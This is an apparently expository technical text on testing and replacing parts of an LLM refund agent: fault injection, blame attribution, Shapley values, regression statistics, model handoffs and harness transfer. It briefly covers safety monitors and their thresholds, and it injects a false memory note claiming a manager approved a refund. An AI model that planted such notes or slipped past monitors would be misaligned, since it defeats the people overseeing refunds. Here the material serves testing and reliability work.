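| Retriever to main model | Last year's policy, with a 60-day limit | No refund for an order delivered 45 days ago |
| Look-up tool to harness | Another customer's order | No details reach the customer, and no money moves |
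| Memory to main model | A false note that a manager approved the refund | The harness finds no approval and blocks the refund |
| Summariser to main model | A summary that omits an earlier refund | The agent checks the order again before paying |

The shop should record where the system stops each fault, if it does. Suppose the shop injects the old policy into 100 conversations. If the main model detects the old date in 30 of them and the monitor stops 20 more, the shop pays 50 wrong refunds. These counts measure recovery directly, so the shop doesn't have to guess at it as in the arithmetic above, but they apply only to the faults it chose to inject.

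Comparing traces from runs with and without the fault shows where the traces begin to differ. Two normal runs also differ, so the shop should compare how often a given event, such as a second look-up before payment, occurs over many runs of each kind.

The last step is to test the whole agent as a user would. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng et al., 2026) automated this for five real agents that work with email, files and personnel questions. Separate language-model agents write the test, prepare the environment, operate the agent through its screen, and check the results. In one test, the open-source agent Open Interpreter had to back up files but looked in the wrong folder. When the researchers gave the whole test to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, it tried to fix the error by making the backup itself. A script written by a language model crashed. SpecOps reported the bug because one of its agents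 was responsible only for checking the results.

Across the five agents, SpecOps found 164 real bugs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct and the share of bugs found, was 0.89. Each test took less than eight minutes and cost less than 73 cents, which a small company can afford. But testing through the screen only shows that the agent failed, and somebody still has to find the cause.

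### Kinds of failure in systems with several agents

It can be nearly impossible to find the cause of a fault without a trace of what the system did. Ge and colleagues describe user complaints that Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which one agent delegates searches to others, missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether bad queries, poor choice of sources or broken tools were the cause until they added tracing to the live system.

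Most research on locating faults concerns systems like this one, with several agents in different roles. The best-known list of what goes wrong in them is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 14 types of failure in three groups. For a refund agent that receives its cases from a sorting agent, the groups might look like this:

- System design: nobody has told the sorting agent what to do with a message about two orders.
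- Misalignment between agents: the sorting agent knows that the kettle arrived cracked, but doesn't pass this on.
- Task verification: the refund agent closes the case without checking that the payment went through.

Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled traces on a larger scale, and the collection now covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*. The annotators' agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model labels the rest equally well.

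The mix of failures also depends on the system. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of multi-agent methods in one codebase, examined AgentVerse, which begins by having a model recruit a team of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, format errors caused 53% of AgentVerse's failures on one set of exam questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. A more forgiving parser or constrained decoding would have prevented these failures, but someone who read only the wrong answers might have blamed the model's mathematics.

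Some failures don't fit a single type. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because several causes often interact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* clearly assigns two of its three case studies to a MAST category, but the third, in which agents settled on a midpoint between their views, matched no single category. These categories can help the shop decide what to look for, but it still needs to find where a particular run went wrong.

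### Finding the step that caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the step that caused a run to fail. They call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps alone and adjusting the later ones, would make the failed run succeed. If a run has several decisive mistakes, they count the earliest as the cause.

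Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, nearly half an hour for each, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The failures came from 127 systems answering questions meant for a general assistant. An algorithm generated most of the systems, and the runs of those systems had at most ten steps. Another system, Magentic-One, was carefully built by hand and had runs of up to 130 steps.

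GPT-4o then tried three ways of finding the same agent and step. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table shows how often it was right, averaged over tests in which it was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
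|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Repeated halving | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |

Reading the whole log was clearly the best way to identify the agent at fault. No method found the faulty step much more often than guessing would, and on the longest logs all three were almost never right. Allowing an error of five steps in either direction raised the best result for Magentic-One to 43%, which would at least give a person a place to start reading.

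Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about totals. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web browser agent as the one that caused the most failures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that always blamed that agent would have got the same result.

Current models should do better than GPT-4o, which is old, but a stronger model was not enough in 2025, when neither OpenAI's o1 nor DeepSeek's R1 consistently beat it on Magentic-One's failures. Researchers have since tried other methods, and *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several. A2P guides a model through what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and *DCFA* (2026) also uses ideas from causal reasoning. AgenTracer is a small model trained on failures whose causes are known, either because researchers injected the fault or because they replayed the run with a step changed.

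Another method adapts spectrum analysis, which programmers have long used to find faults in ordinary code. It compares how often something happens in failed and successful runs. If an outdated policy paragraph appears in 30 of the shop's 40 failed conversations but only 5 of its 460 successful ones (illustrative figures), that paragraph is a good place to start looking for the fault. But it might not be causing the failures if the retriever returns it mainly for complaints that are difficult anyway.

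To test whether a suspect output caused a conversation to fail, the shop can replace it with a correct one and let the real system continue from there. It has to do this many times, because a conversation that fails 60% of the time will succeed on 40% of reruns without any correction. If the agent fails in 12 of 20 ordinary reruns, 11 of 20 with a corrected summary and 1 of 20 with the correct policy paragraph, the original policy paragraph is very probably the cause.

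Even perfect experiments would leave some cases unclear. Suppose the retriever returns last year's policy, the main model proposes a late refund, and the monitor approves it. Correcting any of the three would have prevented the refund. Under the definition, the fault lies with the retriever because it acted first, but the easiest repair may be to give the monitor the current policy.

The definition also leaves unclear whether adjusting the later steps removes all the later mistakes. If it does, an early slip that did no harm can count as the decisive mistake. If the later mistakes remain, a run with two separate fatal mistakes has no decisive one, because correcting either leaves the other. In such cases it makes more sense for the shop to record all the contributing faults and decide separately which to repair.

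### Crediting modules by exchanging them

Builders also need to know how much each part contributes to the agent's overall results. They can replace one part and measure the difference, but the difference may depend on which other parts are in place.

Suppose the shop is considering a new retriever and a new main model, and measures all four combinations (illustrative figures).

| | Old main model | New main model |
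|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 70% | 80% |
| New retriever | 74% | 92% |

Replacing only the retriever adds 4 points, and replacing only the model adds 10. Replacing both adds 22, which is more than the two separate gains combined. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the 22 points by averaging each part's gain over every order in which the shop could install the parts. The retriever adds 4 points if installed first and 12 if installed second, an average of 8. The model adds 10 points if installed first and 18 if installed second, an average of 14.

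For n modules, the Shapley value of module i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other modules, |S| is the number of modules in S, and v(S) is the success rate when the modules in S are new and the rest are old.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to agents with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A small model, Llama 3 8B, ran all four at first. The researchers then replaced it with another model in each of the 16 possible sets of modules and measured the success rate each time. They did this with nine models on seven kinds of task.

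The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on algebra problems show why the combinations matter. With Llama in every module, the agent solved 21.6% of the problems. Using Claude only for planning gave 18.4%, which the paper's text mistakenly calls an improvement. Using Claude for planning and action gave 63.2%, and adding reasoning gave 78.0%. A shop that tested only the new planner would have seen no benefit. (The fall to 18.4% amounts to about eight problems out of 250, so it may be due to chance.)

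Yang and colleagues also built agents by choosing the model with the highest Shapley value for each module. This combination succeeded on 43.3% of shopping tasks, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. On mathematics it solved 83.8%, compared with 86.6% when Qwen 2.5 ran all four modules. Both differences are small for the number of tasks, but the mathematics result is a warning that choosing the highest-scoring model for each module may not produce the best agent.

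Shapley values depend on the default model too. When the researchers changed the default from Llama to GPT-3.5 on one task, 92% of pairs of models kept their order in the reasoning module, but only 58% did in the reflection module, where chance would give 50%. They report 85% consistency overall, although the figures for the four modules average 77%.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) applied the same method to five optional parts: tool use, a planning instruction, working memory, step-by-step reasoning and a self-criticism prompt. On questions that require facts from several texts, a small Llama model averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. Planning had a negative Shapley value, so adding it lowered the agent's score on average.

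This effect seems to shrink in stronger models. Adding self-criticism to tool use lowered the small model's score but raised that of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The extra parts made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu also stresses that some smaller set of parts matched or beat the full set in every setting, but the best of many alternatives will often win by luck. The result from ten repetitions is stronger evidence, and it gives the shop a good reason to check whether each part of its agent is worth keeping.

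A Shapley value is an average, so it can't explain why a particular customer got the wrong refund. It also carries the uncertainty of every success rate used to calculate it. If each figure in the shop's table came from 500 separate tasks, the retriever's 8 points would have a 95% interval of roughly 4.5 to 11.5. Five parts have 32 combinations, which would require 16,000 conversations at 500 each. A more practical approach is to narrow the search to two or three parts with the staged tests and traces, then test only those in all combinations.

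## Replacing a component and checking what changed

Putting a new part into a live agent affects customers, unlike trying it in a test environment. Even if the old part is worse on average, the agent's operators know its faults and have adjusted the rest of the agent to suit it, so a better part can still cause new failures.

### The procedure

The shop can follow the same seven steps for any part:

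1. Fix the version of everything, including the prompt, the tool descriptions, the monitor's threshold and the test set, and change only one part at a time.
2. List what depends on the old part, both through its interface and through unwritten patterns in its behaviour.
3. Run the contract tests on the old and new versions.
4. Run the agent with each version on the same tasks and compare the results task by task.
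5. Run the new part alongside the old one on live inputs, and record what it would have done without letting it act.
6. Release it to a small share of customers, with a written rule for when to stop.
7. Keep the old part ready to return until the new one has handled enough live cases.

The tests should include past failures as well as everyday tasks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of both and running it automatically whenever someone changes the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the documents. A change in the output counts as a failure if it breaks a constraint, for example by introducing a factual error, but not if only the wording differs.

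With ordinary code, testers can often save time by rerunning only the tests that a change could affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an agent under continuous development, points out that testers can't tell directly from a change to an agent which test questions it affects. Rewording one sentence in the shop's prompt could affect any of its tasks, so the shop has to rerun the whole test set or a random sample of it.

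The small release mostly limits damage, and it can miss rare faults. If the shop sees 100 conversations with the new part in the first week, a fault that affects one conversation in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing. The shop should keep each customer on one version during the release, so that no conversation changes version halfway. In a regulated field, it may also need approval before the small release.

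### Tools and retrievers

A tool is the easiest part to replace because it has a written contract. When the shop changes its payment provider, the new adapter must pass the old one's contract tests, and the shop can compare the two services' replies on test accounts. The shop can't let both services issue real refunds, since the customer would be refunded twice, but the new adapter can check each live request and stop just before issuing the refund.

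A refund normally has to go through the provider that took the payment, so the shop will need its old provider for at least 30 days after the switch, while its policy still allows refunds on earlier orders. The harness should therefore send each refund to the provider that took the payment for that order. This also prevents the shop from paying a refund twice if the request times out just before the switch, because the retry goes to the provider that received the original request.

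Replacing a retriever is harder, mainly because its index stores the list of numbers that the embedding model produced for each policy paragraph. Different embedding models represent meaning differently, so the 17th number in one model's list doesn't correspond to the 17th in another's. If the shop changes its embedding model, it therefore usually has to process every paragraph again.

If the new embedding model's lists of numbers have a different length, the database will probably raise an error. If the length is the same, the retriever returns worse passages without an error. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured this effect with two versions of an embedding model that both produce 1,024 numbers. Two small language models answered questions about 48 invented histories, using the passages the retriever found.

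| Index | Correct answers | Right evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | 52.1% |
| New version only | 54.5% | 60.0% |

The half-finished migration lost more than half of the possible gain, but it looked like a success because accuracy still rose by five points and nothing failed. Goyal and Ray recommend building a complete second index and switching only when it is ready. Building the second index cost about 1.3 cents per history in their tests, so the shop has little reason to use a half-migrated one. The old index should stay in place so that the shop can switch back.

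*Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen et al., 2020) tries to avoid rebuilding the index by training a new image-recognition model so that its lists remain comparable with the old model's. This restricts what the new model can learn, and the shop can't retrain a provider's embedding model anyway.

The shop also has to reset any similarity cut-off. If the old retriever dropped paragraphs that scored below 0.75, the new one might drop nearly everything at that setting. Once the new retriever finds the right paragraphs more often than the old one on the same messages, the shop should retest the whole agent.

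### Monitors

A new monitor is easy to run alongside the old one. It can score every live refund while the old monitor still controls which refunds are held, and people can review the cases where the two monitors' results differ.

The old monitor's threshold may not suit the new one, because a score of 0.8 from one model need not mean the same as 0.8 from another. To illustrate, suppose the old monitor, with a threshold of 0.80, catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted refunds. On the same labelled refunds, the new monitor catches only 60% of violations at 0.80, but at 0.35 it catches 93% and wrongly flags only 0.9% of permitted refunds, which is better than the old monitor on both measures. The shop should choose the new threshold on one set of labelled refunds and measure the result on another, because a threshold chosen to suit one set tends to do worse on the next.

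The threshold also needs checking when the main model changes and the monitor stays the same. Suppose a better main model halves the number of violations, from 100 to 50 in 100,000 refunds. If the monitor still catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other refunds, only about 4% of its alerts are now correct, down from 8%. The reviewers do almost as much work to catch half as many violations. The new model's remaining mistakes may also be harder for the monitor to detect, especially if the two now share a model.

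### Comparing two main models on the same tasks

The main model is the hardest part to replace. The prompt, the tool descriptions, the parser, the monitor and the saved case notes all depend on it, and its contract tests cover only a small part of what the shop wants from it. Most of the evidence about a replacement therefore has to come from comparing the old and new models on the same tasks.

Suppose, for illustration, that the old model passes 450 of 500 tasks and the new one passes 460. The new model appears slightly better, but a table of the paired results is more informative than these totals.

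| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 425 | 25 | 450 |
| Old model fails | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 460 | 40 | 500 |

The 440 tasks with the same result under both models say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the other 60. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to be a new failure as a new success. With b new failures and c new successes, the statistic is

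(b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 35)² / (25 + 35) = 1.67.

If the two models were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. It would be 1.67 or more about 20% of the time, so the improvement is not statistically significant. With 60 changed results, the shop would have needed a split of at least 38 to 22 for significance.

The same totals would have been much stronger evidence if the new model had fixed ten tasks and broken none. It would still have passed 460, but the statistic would have been 10. Because the totals can't distinguish these cases, the shop needs to save the result of every task.

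A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the models are equally good either. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about one point worse to five points better. If the shop had decided in advance to accept a new model unless it could be more than two points worse, this result would be good enough. It is often more sensible to test whether the new model is at most slightly worse than to test whether it is better, because the shop may want it for its price or speed.

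Totals also don't show how serious the failures are. The 35 fixes might be clearer messages to customers, and the 25 new failures might include refunds to people who should not get them. The shop should therefore read the new failures and set a separate limit for the dangerous ones.

If a language model judges the conversations, its error rates may differ between the two versions. Suppose both models succeed 90% of the time and the judge accepts 98% of good conversations from either. If it accepts 40% of the old model's bad conversations but 60% of the new model's, the new model appears two points better. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) investigates such errors across 595 pairs of agents, and considers having people audit the same tasks for both versions. The shop could use such an audit to check cheaply whether its two-point gain is real.

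### Which regressions are real

An unchanged language model can pass 25 tasks on one run and fail them on the next, so the 25 tasks that passed before and fail now may not be regressions. Suppose the old model always passes 400 of the tasks and passes each of the other 100 half the time. It will pass about 450 tasks on any run. If the shop runs it twice, about 25 tasks will pass the first time and fail the second, and another 25 will do the reverse.

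To find the real regressions, the shop can rerun the 25 tasks 20 times with each model. It should leave out the original runs, because it chose these tasks for their original results. Three tasks might then look like this (illustrative figures):

| Task | Old model | New model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a late parcel | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | A real regression |
| Cracked kettle | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | An unreliable task under both models |
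| Scratched toaster | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | Unclear; needs more runs |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if a task's success rate has not changed. The testing tool agentrial, which *AgentAssay* describes, applies it to repeated runs of two versions. But 25 separate tests at the usual 5% level could easily produce a false alarm, so a stricter limit divides the 5% by 25, giving 0.2%. If the old model passes a task in all 20 runs, the new one counts as a regression under that limit only if it passes 11 or fewer of its 20 runs.

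*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a similar method from clinical psychology, where therapists need to know whether a patient has improved or just scored differently on the day. It divides the change in a test item's success rate by the error expected from repeated measurement, and counts the change as reliable if the ratio exceeds 1.96. The paper also notes that a two-point rise in the total, as in the shop's comparison, could come from at least three different patterns of change in individual items.

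Rerunning only the new failures misses some real regressions. If the new model's success rate on a task has fallen from 100% to 70%, the model will usually still pass it on the first run, and the task will end up among the 425. The shop should rerun a random sample of those too, and every task where a failure would be expensive.

Even with good statistics, people have to judge many of the results. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a system that scores each step of an agent's work separately. In a pilot, it flagged 23 regressions, of which 8 were genuine, 12 were borderline and 3 were false alarms. In one case, someone replaced a structured instruction in a customer-service prompt with a free-form one, and the agent filled in the account look-up less accurately. The team restored the old prompt within hours. Finding the cause would have taken longer by scoring the whole conversation, which the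 paper reports needs four times as many test cases to detect the same change.

### How often updates break things

Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a task that the old model passes and the new one fails. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's passes that turn into failures. For the shop, it is 25/450, or 5.6%.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In five updates that stayed within a model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a set of 164 programming problems, each new model still failed 10 to 17 that the old model had solved. Each model ran only once, at temperature zero, so the results can't show whether the old model would still solve these problems and the new one still fail them if they were worded slightly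 differently.

If the shop could predict which conversations a new model will get wrong, it could send those back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. On multiple-choice questions, the best was low confidence, meaning the new model gave its chosen answer a low probability. On programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities the old and new models gave to the same answer often helped. No sign worked best for every task and update. At least in programming, the problems that the new model newly got wrong were not simply the ones on which the old model had been least confident.

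Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model clearly helped in only one of three examples, where it prevented 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The gains are limited because the old model also gets some requests wrong that the new one would have handled correctly. The researchers chose the warning sign used to identify risky requests in each example after seeing the results, so a live system would probably do somewhat worse. Most of the signs also require access to a model's internal numbers, which commercial providers rarely give.

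Larger commercial models have regressions too, often in format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check of several Claude models on programming tasks. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra layers of data. A harness that expected the old format would fail on both, even if the answers were otherwise correct. The paper also reports that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and suggests that the provider had silently changed something. Ordinary sampling could also explain the difference, and only repeated runs on both days could have shown which explanation was right.

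### Conversations and notes from the old model

Running a new main model alongside the old one shows how the new model would handle a case only until the two first propose different actions. The shop can give the new model the live context at each turn and record its proposal, but the customer replies to the old model's message. After the first disagreement, the new model is continuing the old one's work. The shop should therefore count the first disagreement in each conversation and have people judge which proposal was better. Replaying recorded cases in batches, as *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests, has the same limitation but doesn't touch any live system.

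If the shop switches models during a conversation, the new model may also have to continue the old one's work. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied such handoffs in *The Handoff Tax*, using 58,000 runs of coding agents. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 61% of the tasks in the comparison, and the stronger Opus 4.7 solved 79%. When Opus took over partway through with Haiku's full history, it solved 69% at $1.61 per task, averaged over seven switching points. When Opus ignored Haiku's work and started again, it solved 79% at $0.90 per task, including the cost of the discarded work.

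Opus did slightly better, at 72%, when it received Haiku's edited files without the history. Removing the history helped a pair of GPT-5.6 models much more, raising success from 68% to 80%. When the stronger model handed work to the weaker one, removing the history made the weaker model do worse in both families. The history therefore seems to help when it comes from a stronger model and hurt when it comes from a weaker one.

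In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the model between sessions of longer tasks, such as buying a series of compatible products, and found that the new model tended to adopt its predecessor's habits. With its own history, the small Qwen3.5-4B used about four words per product search, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B used about eight. In one example, the small model wrote more detailed searches after inheriting the large one's history, and bought the right item where it would otherwise have bought the wrong one. Bad habits carried over too. After inheriting the small model's history, the large one mentioned checking its work about as rarely as the small one did.

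The table shows the average percentage of remaining tasks that the new model completed in online shopping, travel planning and web search.

| Old model → new model | New model's own history | Old model's full history | Summary of old model's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3 | 23.7 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.8 | 38.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2 | 28.6 | 14.7 |
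| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash → Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2 | 28.2 | 16.9 |

A summary helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one, and hurt when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. Part of the effect comes from the old model's mistakes, such as wrong purchases, rather than its habits. When Choi and colleagues compared only cases where both histories had the same successes and failures, the large Qwen model's loss in shopping shrank from 33 points to 15.

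Summaries did most of their harm in shopping, where the small Qwen model's score fell from 47.5 with the large model's full history to 10.7 with a summary. In web search, its score fell only from 12.3 to 11.7. In coding, Ganz and colleagues found that a summary written by the stronger model worked about as well as its full history. The advice to keep a stronger model's full history is therefore less certain than the advice to shorten a weaker model's history.

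Which model is stronger also depends on the task. Gemma 4 31B was slightly better than Qwen3.5-27B at shopping but much worse at travel planning. When Qwen was given Gemma's full travel history, its score fell from 51.8 to 29.7, and a summary restored it to 51.6. The shop can avoid most of this problem by letting the old model finish its open conversations and using the new one only for new conversations. The same applies if the shop has to return to the old model.

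However, customers come back, and a new model then has to work from case notes the old one wrote. Goyal and Ray had two small models write notes about the same histories and answer questions from each other's notes. Qwen answered 47% of the questions correctly from its own notes but only 34% from Llama's. Llama improved from 38% with its own notes to 48% with Qwen's. The average effect was close to zero, so the average alone would have hidden Qwen's 13-point loss. About 80% of the accuracy lost with notes came from facts that the writer had left out or damaged, which the new model could not have recovered by reading more carefully.

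Facts stored in fixed fields were almost unaffected by the exchange, with changes of about a tenth of a point. The fields were designed for these histories, so real customers' messages would fit less neatly. Still, the shop should store amounts, dates and approvals as database fields and use free-form notes only for the rest. It should also keep the original conversations for as long as its privacy rules allow. With the originals, Qwen rebuilt the notes to at least 90% of their normal usefulness in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of 76 cents. Llama rebuilt none to that level because it reached its output limit. Without the originals, neither model succeeded in any case.

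Reloading the same instructions and memories does not guarantee the same behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure, then pressed them to break workplace rules. The description and memories raised Gemma 4's rate of compliance by 5.8 percentage points, to 97%. The changes for DeepSeek (up 1.2 points) and GLM (down 0.2 points) could easily be due to chance.

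Kang and colleagues also reran each model with nothing changed, a good way to measure background noise. Compliance differed by less than one point between these runs, and by 3.3, 2.5 and 0.7 points between pairs of models. The evidence for the 2.5-point difference is weak because its 95% interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. All the questions also came from only 12 scenarios. A firmer finding is that every model in every run had promised strong compliance beforehand, so asking a new model whether it will follow the refund policy is a useless test.

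### Whether the old harness suits the new model

The shop wrote its harness and prompt around the old model, so a comparison that changes only the model may be unfair to the new one. *HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the harness can matter. A coding agent wrote the harness for a four-part system, then repeatedly revised it in response to the system's failures. On online shopping tasks scored from 0 to 1, the same small Gemma 4 model averaged about 0.41 without a harness, 0.06 with the first version and 0.59 with the final one. This supports Nowaczyk's emphasis on architecture, although buying the right product does not show that a system fails safely.

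A harness developed for one model can also work well with another. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 12% of the test tasks without a harness and about 70% with one developed for it in the same way. When Qiu and colleagues replaced Qwen with the small Gemma 4 model and kept the same harness, the system succeeded on 69%.

With Ornith 1.5, the same harness reached only 50%. This is surprising because Ornith was made by training Qwen3.5-9B further, while Gemma comes from a different family. A team can't assume that a close relative of its old model is the safest replacement. However, all three models were small, and the transfer test used one benchmark. The researchers also didn't revise the household harness for Gemma or Ornith, so it is unclear how much better those models could have done.

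A harness with useful rules about a task may therefore help many models, but a model may still do better with one designed for it. The shop should first test the new model with the old prompt and harness, to see what would happen if it changed only the model. It can then adapt the prompt to the new model using a separate set of tasks, and run the comparison again. If the adapted version does better, the shop should release the new model and prompt together, and withdraw them together if it has to switch back, because the old model may do badly with the new prompt.

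### When a provider retires a model

Sometimes the provider decides when the replacement happens. Providers withdraw old models, and requests to those models fail after the announced date. The shop can then no longer switch back to the old model or rerun it to check whether a new failure is a regression.

The shop should therefore collect the data it needs while the old model is still available. It can run the 500 tasks several times, save every result and trace, and record the prompt and settings that produced them. If the retiring model also plays the simulated customer or the judge, the shop has to replace it in that role first and then rerun the old agent, so that later results are comparable.

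Withdrawing an embedding model can cause a more abrupt failure. The shop may own its index, but it needs the model that built the index to process each new customer message. When the provider withdraws that model, the unchanged index immediately becomes useless. Before then, the shop has to build a new index from the original policy text with a different embedding model.

A deadline also creates pressure to accept a poor replacement. To resist it, the shop can write down the largest decline it will accept before testing any candidates. If no candidate qualifies in time, it can give the agent less authority, for example by cutting the refund cap from 200 dollars to 50 or by having a person approve every refund. The shop is less likely to need these limits if it keeps a second provider's model tested, with a prompt adapted to that model. The shop could also use an open model and keep its own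 copy, which no provider can withdraw, but it would then have to run the servers itself.

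## What passing tests can and cannot establish about learned behaviour

Whichever main model the shop runs, it has tested that model on a few thousand conversations, and next month's customers will write messages that were not among them. The shop needs a reason to extend its test results to those messages. Testers of ordinary code usually argue that the program treats whole groups of inputs alike, but that argument is weak for a learned component. Random sampling can replace it, but only supports claims about how often the component fails, not about what it will do with a particular message.

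### Groups of inputs that a program treats alike

The computer scientist Marie-Claude Gaudel made the usual argument precise in 1995. Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, starts from the exhaustive test set, which contains every case that a specification covers. Under some basic conditions, a program that passes all of these tests satisfies its specification. The set is generally infinite, so the tester has to run a small part of it and assume something about the rest. One such assumption is the uniformity hypothesis. For a program P, a group of inputs D and a required property Φ, it is

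(∀t₀ ∈ D) (P passes Φ(t₀) ⇒ (∀t ∈ D) P passes Φ(t)).

The hypothesis is that if the program passes with any one member of a group, it passes with all of them. For the refund cap, amounts up to $200.00 form one group and larger amounts form another, so one test from each is enough if the hypothesis holds.

Gaudel advises never presenting a set of tests without its hypotheses. Stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests, and a tester who assumes that the program is correct needs none.

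The groups come from the specification. Gaudel's colleagues applied the method to the door controls of an automatic subway and got 254 tests from 25 rules. Of these tests, 230 concerned the emergency stop, and some combined conditions that the certifiers had not yet considered.

A specification can't show that the program treats all members of a group alike, but a tester can check this by reading the code. The cap is a single comparison, and a reader can see that it has no special rule for amounts ending in 99 cents. Experiments can also help. In one, researchers wrote five sets of 282 tests for a small procedure from a nuclear shutdown system, each using different members of the same groups. They ran the tests on 1,345 deliberately damaged versions of the procedure. Each set caught between 96.5% and 97.8% of them, so the choice of members made little difference.

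### Why the groups are unreliable for a trained network

Testers can also group cases using the shop's refund policy. A cracked kettle and a chipped teapot would belong to the same group if both arrived broken last week. But the main model has no line of code that compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit, so nobody can confirm by reading code that the model groups cases as the policy does.

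Models often respond differently to slightly different inputs that people would group together. Most people would group the parameter names `receiver` and `recipient_id`, but in Li, Qiao and Gao's experiment, recent models were far less likely to choose an email tool when the parameter was called `recipient_id`. A tester who had tried only `receiver` would have drawn the wrong conclusion about `recipient_id`.

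Engineers in other fields can often rely on continuity. If a bridge holds 20 tonnes, it will normally hold 19. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this reasoning doesn't work for software, which fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than excessive stress of an identifiable kind. Programmers can partly compensate by keeping code simple and reading it.

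A neural network's arithmetic is usually continuous, so a small enough change in the numbers it receives changes its output probabilities only slightly. This doesn't help the shop much, because customers can't make arbitrarily small changes to their wording, and the probabilities may differ greatly from one wording to the next. Someone testing a language model therefore can't rely on continuity, and has no readable code to inspect instead.

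Gaudel's basic conditions also fail for a language model that samples its output, because they require a program to behave like a mathematical function. The model can give different outputs for the same input, so passing a test once doesn't show that it will pass again on that input.

Language models can still handle new inputs. The refund agent is useful because it copes with complaints that nobody anticipated. But the shop knows this from experience and can't derive it from the model's design.

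The shop can copy the nuclear experiment to test whether its groups are too broad. It could write the same 100 cases in five versions, with different names, wording and order of details, and run each version several times. If the agent nearly always handles a case correctly in one version and rarely in another, the group is too broad and the shop should split it. If the results are similar across all five versions, the shop has some reason to trust the group, though the agent could still behave differently on a sixth.

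### The argument from 300 passed tests

Richard Hamlet and Jeffrey Voas proposed a way to get more out of a run of successful tests. In *Faults on Its Sleeve* (1993), Hamlet and Voas wanted to avoid direct reliability testing, which they considered impractical at the levels that people want. Suppose the tester knows that any fault in a component would make it fail at least a share h of random tests. A faulty component then passes T independent tests with probability at most

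(1 − h)ᵀ.

If h is 1% and T is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore claim 95% confidence that the component has no faults. The earlier calculation with the same numbers showed only that the failure rate was probably below 1%. The stronger conclusion comes entirely from the assumption that any fault would cause a failure rate of at least 1%.

Even for the refund cap, the assumption needs care. Suppose the cap wrongly refuses refunds of exactly 200 dollars. If the tests use random amounts up to 400 dollars, only one of the 40,000 possible amounts reveals the mistake, and 300 tests have less than a 1% chance of including it. If the tester instead picks at random from 199.99, 200.00 and 200.01, about a third of the tests will reveal it. The inputs don't have to resemble live use, because the aim is to find faults rather than to measure how often customers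 would encounter them.

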